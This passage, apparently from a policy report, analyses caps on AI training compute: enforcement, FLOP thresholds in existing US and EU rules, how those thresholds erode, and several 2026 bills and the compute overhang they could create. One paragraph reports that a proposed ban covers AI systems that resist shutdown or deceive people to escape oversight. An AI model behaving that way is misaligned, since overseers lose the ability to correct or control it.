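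The nuclear record offers mixed evidence that such threats work. Foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme, but North Korea built its weapons under heavy sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, which is too slow when a large cluster can finish a dangerous run in weeks. Only sabotage or force could stop such a run once it had begun, and either could be quick. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a failed attack on one component of an American data centre that would have shut the whole site for months had it succeeded. But attackers have to know which site to hit and prepare beforehand, and leaders have to decide that the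 evidence is good enough. An odd pattern in power records could be an accounting error, and training continues while investigators rule that out. In Gan's model, any delay in carrying out a response reduces the time available to catch a violator by the same amount.

Governments would have more time to respond if they noticed a project while it was still buying chips or building a site. If they waited until training ended, a response could be useless. Barnett points out that the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. Bombing the data centre would not destroy copies that its owner had already moved elsewhere, and nobody can reliably verify that all copies are gone.

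Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also enforce the rules abroad. Enforcement seems likely when the violator is weak. Police can seize a private group's chips within hours of finding them, and a coalition led by the United States and China could put enormous pressure on a small state. But the United States and China could not safely attack each other, and they are the two countries best able to gather many chips in secret. If one caught the other, its most credible response might be to resume training itself, which would end the cap.

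## What compute thresholds in existing law have done

Governments in Europe and the United States have written FLOP thresholds into rules since October 2023. The thresholds now in law trigger duties, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. None of them caps training, so they don't test whether a cap creates an overhang. A long-lasting cap also depends on how well a fixed number keeps its meaning, and the thresholds do provide evidence on that.

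| Rule | Figure (total operations) | Effect above the figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | safety plan, means of shutdown, audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | vetoed September 2024 |
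| US AI diffusion rule (2025) | 10^26 | licence to export the weights of closed models | withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | published reports on new models, incident reports, extra duties for large companies | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | takes effect January 2027 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high figure in American bills to the executive order. It makes the common error of describing the thresholds as FLOP per second, when the laws count total operations.

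### What the rules require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

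Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because very many businesses use it. Providers must test models with systemic risk, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission's strongest measure is to make a provider withdraw a model from the European market, which would not stop anyone from training it.

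California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release such a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law.

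California's SB 1047 would have come closer to controlling training. Before starting a run above the compute threshold, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. But a developer that met the bill's conditions could have trained a model of any size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because its focus on the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence about smaller ones.

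In its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the effective limit would have risen as open-weight models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

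### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A company can estimate training compute in advance but can test a model's capabilities only after training, which is also why the MIRI draft uses compute. In its July 2025 guidelines on the EU Act, the Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that researchers had no easy way to tell which models were capable enough to endanger humanity. Aguirre, who favours a cap of 10^27 FLOP, told the reporters that compute was "sort of the best thing we have" for identifying them. China's government has also considered using compute this way, according to SecurityWeek.

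Training runs that use more compute also cost more. MIRI's estimate implies that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, the amount SB 1047 used as its second test. Lawmakers could therefore promise academics and startups that the rules would not apply to them.

These are good reasons for using compute to decide whom to examine, but a threshold that is accurate enough for that purpose can be too crude for a cap. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model, its developer has to write some reports, and under the EU Act it can contest the presumption. A cap would forbid the same model. If a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, regulators lose information, whereas a cap set too high would allow developers to build it.

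### What the count misses

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that laboratories have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed, and that further efficiency gains could make the thresholds irrelevant to regulators' concerns. If methods improve threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using the methods of October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would take only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

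The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, describes an early version of the bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those trained with that much compute in 2024, so the amount of compute that brought a model under the law would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and the rule would have lost the certainty that made compute attractive as a threshold. The legislature replaced the performance clause with the cost test before passing the bill.

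Another gap is that none of the thresholds counts inference compute, the computation a model uses while working through a problem. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do for an owner with many chips. This gap matters more for a training cap each year as the stock of chips grows.

Laws also differ in which computation they count. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The European guidelines also count computation that a provider uses to generate synthetic training data, which partly closes the loophole created by distillation. If a second company modifies somebody else's model, the guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore add close to 10^25 FLOP of training to a model that originally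 took 3 × 10^25 without taking on a provider's duties. This simplification is tolerable in a reporting rule, because the original developer has already reported, but in a cap it would let a series of companies each lawfully add a large amount of training.

The definitions also differ in small ways that a determined developer could exploit. The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones. Few developers have a reason to redesign their arithmetic to avoid reporting requirements, but a cap that barred them from training the model would give them a much stronger one.

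### How quickly models passed the thresholds

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. When European negotiators agreed on that threshold at the end of the year, at most a handful of models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than thirty.

The American threshold of 10^26 was further above the compute used to train existing models. In September 2024, SecurityWeek reported that no publicly available model met it. Grok-3 was the first to pass it, a month after Trump revoked the order that set it. Developers have since disclosed too little for a reliable count of the models above the threshold, but if the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they now use about fifty times the threshold.

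At that rate of growth, it takes only about 17 months for training runs to reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing run. The leading developers cross it first, and others follow. Reporting rules can remain workable as this happens, because the work they create grows only with the number of companies filing reports. But a regulator with few staff will want to raise the threshold so that it can concentrate on the leaders.

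Better methods, by contrast, give anyone concerned about what models can do a reason to lower the threshold, because models below it keep becoming more capable. A threshold that was well placed when legislators chose it can therefore become, within a few years, too low to single out the leading developers and too high to catch every model with the capabilities that first caused concern.

### Changing the number

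Most of the rules provide for updating their thresholds. The executive order directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed reporting rules that changed the network-speed criterion for large clusters but left the training threshold at 10^26. It never finalized them. The EU Act directs the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, which the Commission can do without new legislation. The July 2025 guidelines left that threshold at 10^25.

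California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions, but only legislators can change them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new figure from 2027. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would be stricter, letting the Energy Department replace the 10^26 figure only with a rule that Congress approved, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to federal bills.

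Lawmakers have mostly responded to the growing number of models by adding tests of company size while keeping the 10^26 threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. The draft keeps the states' compute figure but adds a revenue test for every "frontier developer", whereas the state laws apply one only to the category for larger developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of the draft, drops the revenue test for its basic duties and uses 10^26 alone. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the July text, any developer above that figure would owe transparency and incident reports, while the stricter tiers depend on revenue and spending.

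The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a covered system to be slowed or shut down after an incident.

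A dollar threshold spares regulators from revising a FLOP figure, but it becomes less safe over time because it permits more effective compute each year. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate and training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run just below the limit would have about 1,800 times as much effective compute in five years as it would today. Revenue tests are even less suitable for a cap, because a secret project sells nothing and a state has no revenue of the kind these tests measure.

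If training methods become three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 within five years to hold capability constant. A laboratory with 16 H100s could exceed that lower cap in a month for perhaps $40,000 at current prices. The cap would fall more slowly if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the gain from new methods depends on the size of the training run. But by the end it would apply to the academics and startups that lawmakers had meant to exempt.

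No revision attempted so far has lowered a training threshold. This is weak evidence about what a government would do under a cap, because three years is a short record and a reporting rule that is a few years out of date causes little alarm. Still, the diffusion rule, the only one with a built-in adjustment for technical progress, was designed to loosen. A cap would need officials willing to tighten it every year against the interests of a growing number of developers.

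The federal rules were also short-lived, for reasons unrelated to technology. The executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and the government abandoned the diffusion rule four months after publishing it. Both came from the executive branch, so a new president could undo them more easily than a statute. A long international cap would have to outlast many changes of government.

### A pause at 10^25 operations

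The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would make a compute threshold much closer to a cap. According to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations and provides for yearly adjustments to that figure. During a pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system except to remove dangerous capabilities or make it inoperable. Developers also could not release unpublished advanced models.

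The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until a new federal agency was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls the compute figure a "hard computational ceiling" and notes that both the Senate and House versions are still in committee. They will lapse in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

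The ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is far below what developers now use. Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute, and the largest data centre could pass the ceiling in less than two hours, assuming an optimistic speed.

If the new agency took years to hire staff and write rules, Congress would have imposed a long cap without deciding to, and the first developers to win approval could make a large jump in training compute. The agency could soften the jump by approving gradually larger models, though the bill's sponsors describe a review of whether models are safe, not of how fast the limit should rise.

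Sanders and Casar's bill would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so a foreign company might gain from the overhang without breaking any law. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would start whether or not either was in place.

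A separate, permanent part of the bill would ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, regardless of compute. These traits include helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, resisting shutdown, and deceiving people to escape oversight. Del Schlangen's critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), focuses on the first of the six, the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen argues that, by this description, the bill would make the leading laboratories' current models illegal to develop, possess or fund.

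The objection shows why legislators set thresholds in FLOP. Whether a model "greatly" accelerates research is a matter of judgement, and a developer who could go to prison would want to know the answer before training the model. But a ban based on a model's traits doesn't need to be revised every year as methods improve.

If courts read the traits as broadly as Schlangen does, the law would also affect chips differently than a training cap would. Companies could no longer lawfully run many existing models, so they would lose much of the revenue that pays for new data centres. The stock of chips would then grow more slowly, as supporters of a pause predict, but many chips already installed would have no comparable lawful use.

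Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Combined with the pause on training, it would limit growth of the overhang in the United States, but it would leave existing clusters as they are, and companies could still build abroad.

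### Licences, bounds on growth and overhang

The other two strong bills are only days old. Targeted News Service dates Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to 3 December 2026, and three House members published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. As described there, neither SAFE nor MONITOR sets a fixed limit on training, and the comparison mentions no FLOP figure in either.

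MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Training could continue, so chips would stay in use and the largest lawful run would keep growing. Finished models that the public has not seen could accumulate. If the government refused several releases and then changed its policy, users would see a sudden jump in capability even though developers had advanced steadily. A thief who copied the weights of a blocked model would also gain a larger lead over everyone outside the laboratory. But rival laboratories would have comparable models, which they would not have under a cap on training.

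SAFE goes further. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as public use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Training compute is such an input, so the agency could limit it, then raise the limit in steps or freeze it, without returning to Congress. Hashim and colleagues think this power is enough to ban fully automated AI research. They note that most of the measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

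A reporting threshold creates no overhang, since a developer that keeps a run slightly below it to avoid paperwork can decide to exceed it at any time. The revised FRONTIER Act also creates none, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. A limit under SAFE could create an overhang if the agency kept it fixed. If the limit rose nearly as fast as chips and methods improved, the overhang would stay small, but the limit would also cause little delay.
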